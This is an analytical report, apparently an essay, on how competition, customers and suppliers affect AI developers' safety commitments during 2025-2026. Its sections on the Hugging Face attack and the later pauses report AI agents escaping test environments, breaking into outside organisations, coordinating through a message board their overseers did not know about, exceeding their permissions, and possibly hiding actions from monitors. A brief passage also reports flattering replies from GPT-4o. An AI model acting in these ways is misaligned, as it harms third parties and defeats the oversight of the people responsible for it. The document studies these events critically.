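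Whether a developer's caution still helps when a rival is careless depends on the danger. If anyone can already use the rival's model to plan a biological attack, a second model with the same abilities may add little risk. But if the danger is that developers lose control of their models, caution still helps, because each poorly controlled model could cause a separate accident. Caution also still helps against misuse if the second model is more capable, or if the rival later repairs or withdraws its own.

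Small additions to risk can also accumulate. Suppose a careless release raises the yearly chance of a major attack from 1 to 10 percent, and each similar release after it adds 1 percentage point. If five other developers then made similar releases, each could truthfully call its own addition small, but together they would raise the chance to 15 percent. A rule under which each company considers only its own addition would not account for the combined increase.

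Critics fear that competitor clauses allow the least careful developer to set the standard for everyone. OpenAI's exception limits this by requiring its safeguards to stay above the rival's, but the least careful developer still determines how far OpenAI's safeguards can fall. Suppose safeguards were scored from 0 to 10 and OpenAI stood at 8. If a rival released a model at 4, OpenAI could drop to just above 4. If another rival then released a model at 2, OpenAI could drop to just above 2. OpenAI's separate condition on overall risk might prevent it from dropping that far.

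Conditional promises can also encourage care, because a rival that knows Anthropic will match strong precautions has less reason to fear being careful alone. Amodei makes a broader version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), describing a "Race to the Top" in which a company's good practices attract staff and customers, and competitors copy them to keep up. He says that rivals became much more interested in one practice after job candidates told them it was their reason for choosing Anthropic. This is his own account of his company's influence, so it is weak evidence of the effect's size. His argument also suggests that if Anthropic drops a promise, other companies have less reason to match that practice.

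Karnofsky's concern about biased assessments applies whether or not a promise depends on rivals. Under an unconditional promise, a company is under pressure to find that its model is not dangerous. If the promise binds the company only while it has a clear lead, there is added pressure to find that the lead is small. An exception for rivals' releases adds pressure to find that a competitor is careless. Judgments about rivals may be harder to check, because outsiders would need to know about the capabilities and safeguards of several companies.

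Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, blames the companies for the race they cite as their excuse. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he argues that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic did endorse SB 53, and by November 2026 Amodei was proposing federal rules on testing, audits and the speed of development. Such rules would also bind careless American rivals, which a company's own policy cannot do.

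## What developers did under competition

Published promises leave developers a lot of room, so the effect of competition has to be judged by what they do. In 2025 most of the evidence concerned shortcuts. In 2026 AI agents from several developers broke into other organisations' computers, and some of those developers then paused part of their work. The pauses allow a rough test of whether rivals also slow down when one developer does, or overtake it.

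### Shorter tests and late documents

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to check new models for dangers, down from months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Some testers of o3, which was due out in April 2025, had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months.

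The newspaper's sources, eight people familiar with the testing, blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Both explanations could be true. Automated tests save weeks of work, but they can detect only the problems their designers anticipated, and the GPT-4 tester was describing dangers that took time to find. METR also wrote that it had tested o3 before its release in a relatively short time, though it did not say why. Websites that collect AI statistics give more exact figures for the fall in testing time, but these deserve no weight because they have no verifiable source.

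Safety documents also came late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. About three weeks later, it published the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a document describing the model and its safety tests. Google said the release was experimental, but the public could already use the model. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and its model card on 20 August. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results for six weeks after the release.

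A late document suggests that a company would not delay a release to finish the paperwork, but it does not prove that the company skipped its tests. Competition could explain the unwillingness to delay, and so could the lack of any legal duty to publish on time. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required a report with each new frontier model. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the day of release, 3 September, and added clarifications six days later. The same-day publication may be due more to the law than to any easing of competition.

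### Low grades, but no clear decline

Independent scorecards provide clearer evidence that safety practices are weak than that they are getting worse. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and five other developers received a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had improved slightly since July. The institute is a campaign group, but outside experts assign the grades.

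The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers compile, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The questions and the companies covered also changed, so only part of the drop can reflect companies becoming more secretive.

An outside review in 2026 examined a company more closely than either index did. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, studied OpenAI's internal systems and found several new vulnerabilities. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. The review did not measure the effect of competition, and a company with no close rivals might have had the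 same vulnerabilities.

### A lead that lasts about seven weeks

The developer with the most capable model changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, according to a count by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

GPT-4's six months of testing would last longer than three such leads in a row. Grok 4's model card came out six weeks after the model's release, and a delay that long can cover most of the time a leading model stays ahead. Developers now release smaller updates more often, which would produce both more changes of lead and less testing per model, so the count does not show that frequent changes of lead shortened the tests.

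### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They also broke into four other services, which OpenAI had not named by mid-August, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The agents were trying to complete cybersecurity tests, including ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws on its own. They had been working together for months, leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees did not know about.

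Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. OpenAI investigated and found that its training may have accidentally reinforced this behaviour. It concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

OpenAI attributes the gap in monitoring to its focus on the work it considered riskiest, and none of this establishes that haste made it careless. The computing power that monitoring requires may also have mattered. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its wider monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. On a fixed budget, a developer that monitors everything can therefore run its models about a sixth less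 than one that monitors nothing, a loss that matters more in a close race.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents at other developers. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed in August that its Muse model had hacked another company during a badly configured test. Google did not report until 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about it, that Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

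### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly and reviewed the other work case by case. It announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack. It also stopped Astra work that did not meet new security rules.

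OpenAI announced a partial pause in training on 18 August. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions, on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August. Smaller training runs and work on products continued.

OpenAI said it slowed down because of the attack, the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its internal research. It also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Forlini points to another reason: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had already committed it to pausing development when a model reached the critical level. If that was a reason, the pause is evidence that a developer can keep a written commitment in a close race. But OpenAI let Astra training and testing continue where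 they met the new rules, so it applied the commitment less broadly than Forlini's description implies.

Developers also had reasons to stop that had little to do with promises. A developer whose agents have just escaped needs to repair the test environment before using it again, and may face lawsuits from the owners of the systems the agents entered. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

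### The September pause and the shelved model

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after saying that Astra's hacking ability might be critical. Seventeen days later, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and running them with tools. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training and internal use resumed on 1 October.

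During the 11 days, OpenAI set its own agents to attack the restricted environments. The agents escaped from some environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions before restarting. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the account OpenAI published on 23 October, reports that the agents found no easy way to reach the internet while staying hidden from the monitors.

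Another possible explanation for the pause is a shortage of computing power. Siddiqui reported on 11 September in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) that OpenAI was considering a slowdown while demand for Astra was straining its capacity. The company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A developer short of chips gives up less by pausing training, because it can use the freed chips to serve customers. But the pause followed directly from the escape, so the shortage more likely made the pause easier than caused it.

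News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

Better tests may have contributed to that decision. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and that Astra never did. OpenAI might therefore have caught a fault in GPT-6.1 that it would have missed in the spring. The system card warns, though, that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

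### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks in the summer and halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability. In September Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Both companies had recently found that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and these discoveries are at least as likely as OpenAI's example to explain their decisions.

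Anthropic later delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

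UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic engineers had moved from capability work to safety and security teams, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic also moved sensitive models to isolated computing clusters and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. It separately paused the general release of new frontier models, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) says this pause will last until the company is better at detecting misuse.

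Tech Trenches points out that outsiders cannot verify the November start date Anthropic says it gave up. The newsletter still believes the company delayed something, because Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October mentioned a delay of "more than a month" and a false statement there would carry legal risk. In the prospectus, Anthropic said the delay was meant to protect the model's parameters from theft. Preventing theft reduces the danger to the public, but it also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, so the company would have some reason to do it even if it cared only about profit.

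| Pause | Length | What stopped | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Hugging Face attack; evidence about Astra |
| Anthropic, summer | Several weeks | Riskier training environments; outside hacking tests | Probably Claude's break-ins |
| Meta, by September | Unclear | One Muse model | Safety and security concerns |
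| OpenAI, September | 11 days, to 1 October | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Research model reached the internet |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 | Successor released after seven weeks | Public release | Unauthorised behaviour |
| Anthropic, winter | At least six weeks, to January | Pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to Anthropic |

### Whether rivals slowed down

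Rivals kept releasing models around the time of every pause, which suggests that restraint did not spread from one developer to the next.

| Pause | What rivals released around it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, around the start of September |
| Anthropic and Meta, summer | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 3 September |
| OpenAI, September | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September |
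| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 | Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November; four Gemini 4 models from Google, mid-October to 18 November |
| Anthropic, winter | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November; Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 18 November |

Google is the most useful comparison because its model had also broken into other companies. It does not appear to have announced a pause, and it released more frontier models that autumn than it would need in a typical quarter to keep up with a seven-week lead. The count of Google's releases comes from Freedom Bunker, a weak source, but it is consistent with TecAdmin's list of three Gemini 4 models in November alone.

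However, release dates are a poor guide to what happens inside a company. A model that comes out in September may have finished most of its training in the spring, so a slowdown in August might not affect releases until winter. A developer could also have paused some of its training without telling anyone.

Rivals had little chance to respond. OpenAI announced the August pause after the fact. The September pause was public for less than a week before it ended. Anthropic first disclosed its delay among the risks in its prospectus, and Amodei gave the dates only on 30 November. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down can win a rival's cooperation only if the rival sees the slowdown and has time to react. These pauses therefore provide little evidence of how competitors would respond to a long pause that they could observe from the start.

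In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI says it cannot tell whether other developers keep comparable standards.

### Whether the pausing company lost ground

OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but the public rankings show no lasting loss. At its release, Astra scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 and also behind Muse Spark 1.3 (Willison, 2026). On Artificial Analysis's coding index, it matched Claude Fable 5 at less than half the cost per task. By late November, after two pauses and a shelved release, OpenAI was again roughly level with the other leaders.

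The rankings cannot show whether it would have been ahead without the pauses. In the first section's example of two evenly matched developers, an 11-day delay lowers a developer's chance of winning from 50 percent to about 45 percent, a two-week delay lowers it to 44 percent, and a six-week delay lowers it to about 32 percent. These figures apply if each day of the pause delays the finish by a day. The actual loss should be smaller, because OpenAI kept smaller runs going in August and Anthropic's smaller-scale research is making up part of its delay.

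What Anthropic lost by delaying is harder to judge, since the delay was still running in early December. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches reports that he also said Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Both estimates come from the company, which benefits from appearing to have made sacrifices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own near-term disadvantage, but says that at other times it does not, and that sometimes it has little choice.

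Competition did not prevent these pauses, but it may have limited them. The clearest sign is that Anthropic's waiting period is 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days of every developer. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference to investors who want new models quickly. Amodei describes the 14 days as an experiment that Anthropic may extend, so caution about an untried rule could also explain part of the gap.

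## Customers who press for fewer safeguards, and for more

Customers influence how careful a developer is by choosing what to pay for. A bank that fears leaks will ask for more safeguards, while a customer whose requests the model keeps refusing will ask for fewer. Whether the developer gives in depends largely on what it would lose by saying no.

### How a buyer gains leverage

As Porter argued, buyers have the most leverage when they provide a large share of a supplier's revenue and can switch easily. Few businesses seem to change AI suppliers, though. In a mid-2025 survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, only 11 percent of companies that build on AI models had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Some that stayed were presumably satisfied, so the survey does not show how hard switching is.

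Some buyers can also influence what others buy. A large bank's approval reassures smaller banks, and a government can tell its contractors which products to avoid. Suppose a customer spends C a year, the developer earns R a year from everyone else, and refusing the customer would drive away a share f of that other business. Refusal then costs the developer C + fR a year. The loss from other buyers exceeds the loss of the customer's own spending whenever f is greater than C/R, which is a very small fraction when a small customer deals with a large developer.

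### What the Pentagon demanded

The best-documented case is the dispute between Anthropic and the U.S. Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes the negotiations in detail.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, which had different safeguards and fewer use restrictions than the civilian version. Its terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In talks about a new deployment that autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of every version of Claude. Anthropic agreed, except for those two uses.

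On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon contracts for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, a change it attributed to rivals. Hegseth met the company's leaders the same day. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said many other vendors had never raised concerns like Anthropic's. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. Otherwise the Pentagon would designate it a *supply chain risk*, meaning a supplier whose products could endanger national security systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

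In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused the day before the deadline. He argued that current models were too unreliable for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. On surveillance, he objected that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also called the two threats contradictory, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that Claude was essential.

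The Pentagon mainly argued that a private company should not decide how the military operates. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, told the court that Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception. A commander could reasonably worry about depending on such a call. But Anthropic told the court that it could not alter or shut down Claude once the model was running on classified systems, and Michael did not dispute this.

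### Why the threat outweighed the contract

The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic, signed in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million over two years, or an average of at most $100 million a year. That is about 0.7 percent of the $14 billion run rate Anthropic reported in February 2026, meaning the amount its sales at the time would bring in over a year.

Losing 0.7 percent of its other business would have cost Anthropic as much as losing the contract, and the threat put far more than that at risk. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, that included Amazon, which serves the military and supplies Anthropic with computing power. If Anthropic had seen a 10 percent chance of losing a fifth of its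 sales, the expected loss would have been $280 million a year, nearly three times the contract's annual value.

The law did not allow a ban that broad. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic told customers the same day that a designation could affect only their work on Pentagon contracts. In court, the government's lawyer agreed that Hegseth's wider ban had "absolutely no legal effect at all".

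Even so, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic within days, worried about being associated with it. Deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars were delayed, and some customers cancelled. One partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with weapons. These figures come from Anthropic's statements to the court, and the delayed deals may still go through. Still, they suggest that a threat can work without legal force, because cautious customers may leave before a judge rules.

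Before the dispute, Anthropic expected several hundred million dollars in annual recurring revenue from the public sector in 2026, and billions within five years. Refusing the government therefore put more revenue at risk than the existing contract alone.

Anthropic still refused. It told the court that removing the limits would "undercut Anthropic's core identity". Its staff and other customers might also have objected. Anthropic also believed the wider ban was illegal, which would have made the threat seem less serious.

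The later accounts do not show how much the refusal cost Anthropic. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, citing the company's share prospectus, reports that contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1 percent of its revenue, though the prospectus still warns of material losses from the February order and the designation. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Reuters and Al Jazeera, reports Anthropic's claim that it has missed out on billions of dollars in business.

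But Anthropic as a whole grew quickly. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times), and $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi). The company might have grown faster without the dispute. At the third-quarter rate, $100 million a year is about 0.15 percent of revenue, so the contract itself would now give the Pentagon even less leverage than it did in February.

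### The agreement OpenAI reached

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) quotes some of the wording and claims that the deal had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The table compares the agreement, as amended on 2 March, with the limits Anthropic wanted.

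| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even where the law allows it | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons while models are too unreliable | AI may not direct such weapons on its own where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
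| Enforcement | Terms of use and the model's training | Cloud access only, safety filters that OpenAI runs and updates, and cleared OpenAI staff |

OpenAI accepted the principle of "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had refused to accept without exceptions. The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon depends on what the law and the Pentagon require, so a change in policy could in principle allow more. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's rules even if they change later, but in the published wording only the directive on testing weapons is tied to a dated version.

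The agreement may be stricter in other respects. A developer that runs its own filters can block a forbidden use, whereas terms of use only give it grounds to complain afterwards. The March amendment also covers purchased personal data, which Amodei had cited as an example of surveillance that is currently legal. It records the Pentagon's assurance that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

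One of the Pentagon's stated reasons for designating Anthropic was that the company could supposedly keep updating its product. But the Pentagon accepted an arrangement in which OpenAI controls and updates its own filters, so technical control does not fully explain why the Pentagon treated the two companies so differently.

Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, said that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same compromise that Anthropic rejected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. Competition gave the Pentagon much of its leverage, because other developers could supply AI for the uses Anthropic objected to. OpenAI did give its rival some support, telling the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk and asking the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer.

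Changing suppliers still took time. The Pentagon allowed up to six months to remove Claude. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) offered to keep providing it at nominal cost during the transition. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

### Two designations and two courts

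The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws in early March, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In his memorandum recommending the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic had been increasingly "hostile" in the press. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation and the wider bans on 26 March, finding that they were probably illegal punishment for criticising the government. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) reports that Microsoft and other organisations filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

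The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Thubron reports in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that the judges saw the risk to Anthropic as mainly financial and gave more weight to the military's wartime needs.

The final rulings also differed, partly because the laws define a supply chain risk differently. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the California case requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". Lin ruled on 27 August that openly enforcing contract terms did not qualify. The law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. On 25 September the appeals court ruled two to one that Anthropic did this when it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that its motive did not matter. The dissenting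 judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, objected that the law does not cover honest enforcement of restrictions, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The Washington ruling matters to other developers because it allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier over a safeguard built into its model. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials argue that no company can promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation. However, the ruling concerns national security purchases and does not prevent a developer from selling the same model elsewhere.

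Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The designation remained in force in late November, when Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

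Other parts of the government are still customers. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic had opened its cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to public-sector security teams that pass the company's checks. A buyer with few comparable alternatives may accept conditions that it would otherwise resist.

### The return of GPT-4o

Small customers can also have leverage if many of them complain together. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the older model GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users objected immediately, and some described losing a companion whose warmth the new model lacked. Within days, OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again. A subscriber paying $20 a month has almost no influence alone but can cancel easily, and OpenAI could see thousands of complaints at once.

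The episode shows that consumers can quickly get a company to reverse a product decision. But OpenAI had removed GPT-4o mainly to simplify ChatGPT, so bringing it back did not break a safety commitment. The company also kept GPT-5 as the default.

Safety was still relevant, because GPT-4o tended to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew an update to it in April 2025 for this reason, and later reported that GPT-5 reduced such replies from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent in its tests. Some of what users missed may have been closely related to the flattery OpenAI was trying to reduce. Their complaints show that a developer may lose goodwill when it corrects a fault that customers experience as kindness. Those customers did not necessarily want a less safe model, since people can like a friendly tone without wanting bad advice.

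OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite new protests. OpenAI said that only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing the model on a given day. Those users cared a great deal, but they were too few to have the same leverage as before.

### What business customers ask for

Business customers often want more protection than consumers do. Menlo Ventures asked 600 American technology buyers in 2024 why they changed AI models. Security and safety came first, at 46 percent, followed by price at 44 percent and performance at 42 percent. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Menlo also invests in Anthropic, which markets itself as a careful developer. The survey combined security and safety in one answer, so it is unclear how many buyers were thinking of anything beyond their own data.

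Contracts and purchasing rules are better evidence, because a supplier has to meet them to make the sale. The Pentagon put Anthropic through an 18-month vetting process before clearing it for top-secret work. Claude also had to meet federal security standards for cloud services. OpenAI's agreement refers to a Pentagon directive that requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Pentagon therefore demanded stronger security and reliability while also asking for fewer limits on use.

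These demands all protect the buyer. A company suffers if a model it buys leaks trade secrets or fails at work, so it has reason to pay for security and reliability. It has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same model to plan an attack. Customer pressure can therefore reduce harms to customers while leaving most of the hazard externality in place.

Some customer demands may conflict with safety. Businesses often want a supplier to delete their data quickly, but a developer may need stored conversations to detect misuse. The commentator thezvi lists data retention on Anthropic's Fable models among several possible reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, along with competition from OpenAI's Astra and dissatisfaction with some Claude models. Nobody has measured how many sales Anthropic has lost because of the retention rules.

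Developers have also gained and lost customers over their principles. Claude became the top free app in Apple's US store at the end of February 2026, when the Pentagon dispute was in the news. Some new users probably approved of Anthropic's stand, but others may simply have heard of Claude for the first time. Amodei says that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If he is right, that is more than the Pentagon contract could have paid.

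### Disputes that stay private

Public disputes are probably a poor sample of what customers ask for. If a developer loosens a safeguard to win a contract, neither side has much reason to announce it. A request is more likely to become public when the developer refuses and the customer retaliates.

Suppose 50 customers ask a developer for looser terms. The developer agrees to 40 of the requests, 8 customers drop theirs, and 2 refusals lead to public arguments. An outsider would see only the 2 refusals, even though the developer agreed to 80 percent of the requests. The bias can also hide customers' influence in favor of safety. A hospital that insists on extra tests and gets them will rarely make the news, and neither will a customer that chooses a safer competitor without saying why.

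The Pentagon case shows signs of such private bargaining. Anthropic had already relaxed some restrictions for Claude Gov, a concession that attracted far less attention than its later refusal. OpenAI claims that other developers, which it does not name, have reduced or removed safety guardrails for national security customers.

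## Suppliers of chips, computing capacity and capital

AI developers rent most of their computing capacity, often from companies that sell competing models or own shares in the developers. Relying on these suppliers can make it harder for a developer to slow down, because it must still pay its bills during a pause, and a supplier that is also a rival can withdraw capacity or favour its own models. Investors also expect growth in return for their capital.

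### Who has leverage along the chain

Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced processors. When chips are scarce, these companies largely decide who gets them first. Nvidia, which designs the most widely used AI chips, also has a lot of leverage, but Google and Amazon now design their own chips. A developer that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's still depends on TSMC and the memory makers.

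Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest providers of cloud capacity, and newer ones include Nscale, Lambda and SpaceX. A developer has more leverage over these providers if it can move its work elsewhere. Anthropic has built software that spreads its workloads across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026).

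Companies further down the supply chain build products on the models, such as the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf. These companies can switch models easily, but only a few models are good enough for demanding work, and the developers of those models also sell coding tools.

Developers therefore have to pay suppliers for years, while their customers can leave quickly. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. Many of their contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years.

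### Anthropic's contracts and shareholders

Anthropic's share prospectus shows how much suppliers, rivals and shareholders overlap. The table gives the five largest contracts with stated amounts, as compiled in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), with one substitution. Microsoft's contract, which is slightly larger than Nscale's, replaces a second chip deal involving Google because the size of that deal is only an estimate.

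| Supplier | Amount and term | Can Anthropic leave early? | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion, in five-year leases | Only on default | Helps Google make its AI chips |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 | Owns the rival developer xAI |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion, to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google | Shareholder and rival developer |
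| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon | Shareholder |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to May 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered | Shareholder, and also a large shareholder in OpenAI |

The contracts Tom's Hardware could identify add up to about $800 billion, but that total mixes minimums, upper limits and estimates. Reuters, which examined an earlier, confidential version of the prospectus, gives a firmer indication of how much Anthropic is bound to pay. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026) cites Reuters' finding that Anthropic either could not cancel about 80 percent of a planned $518 billion or would owe it regardless of use.

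Some suppliers also invest in the developers that buy from them. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon invested another $5 billion in April 2026 and may add up to $20 billion if Anthropic reaches certain milestones, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If those milestones depend on sales, a pause that drove customers away could also delay the investment.

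Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic, according to court filings reported by *The New York Times* in March 2025, and Microsoft said in October 2025 that it held about 27 percent of OpenAI. Both developers have raised a lot of money since then, so these percentages have probably changed.

Anthropic's strategic business partners get little formal control from their stakes in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) reports that they mostly hold non-voting shares. Their influence comes mainly from the computing capacity and money they provide.

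### What a two-month pause would cost

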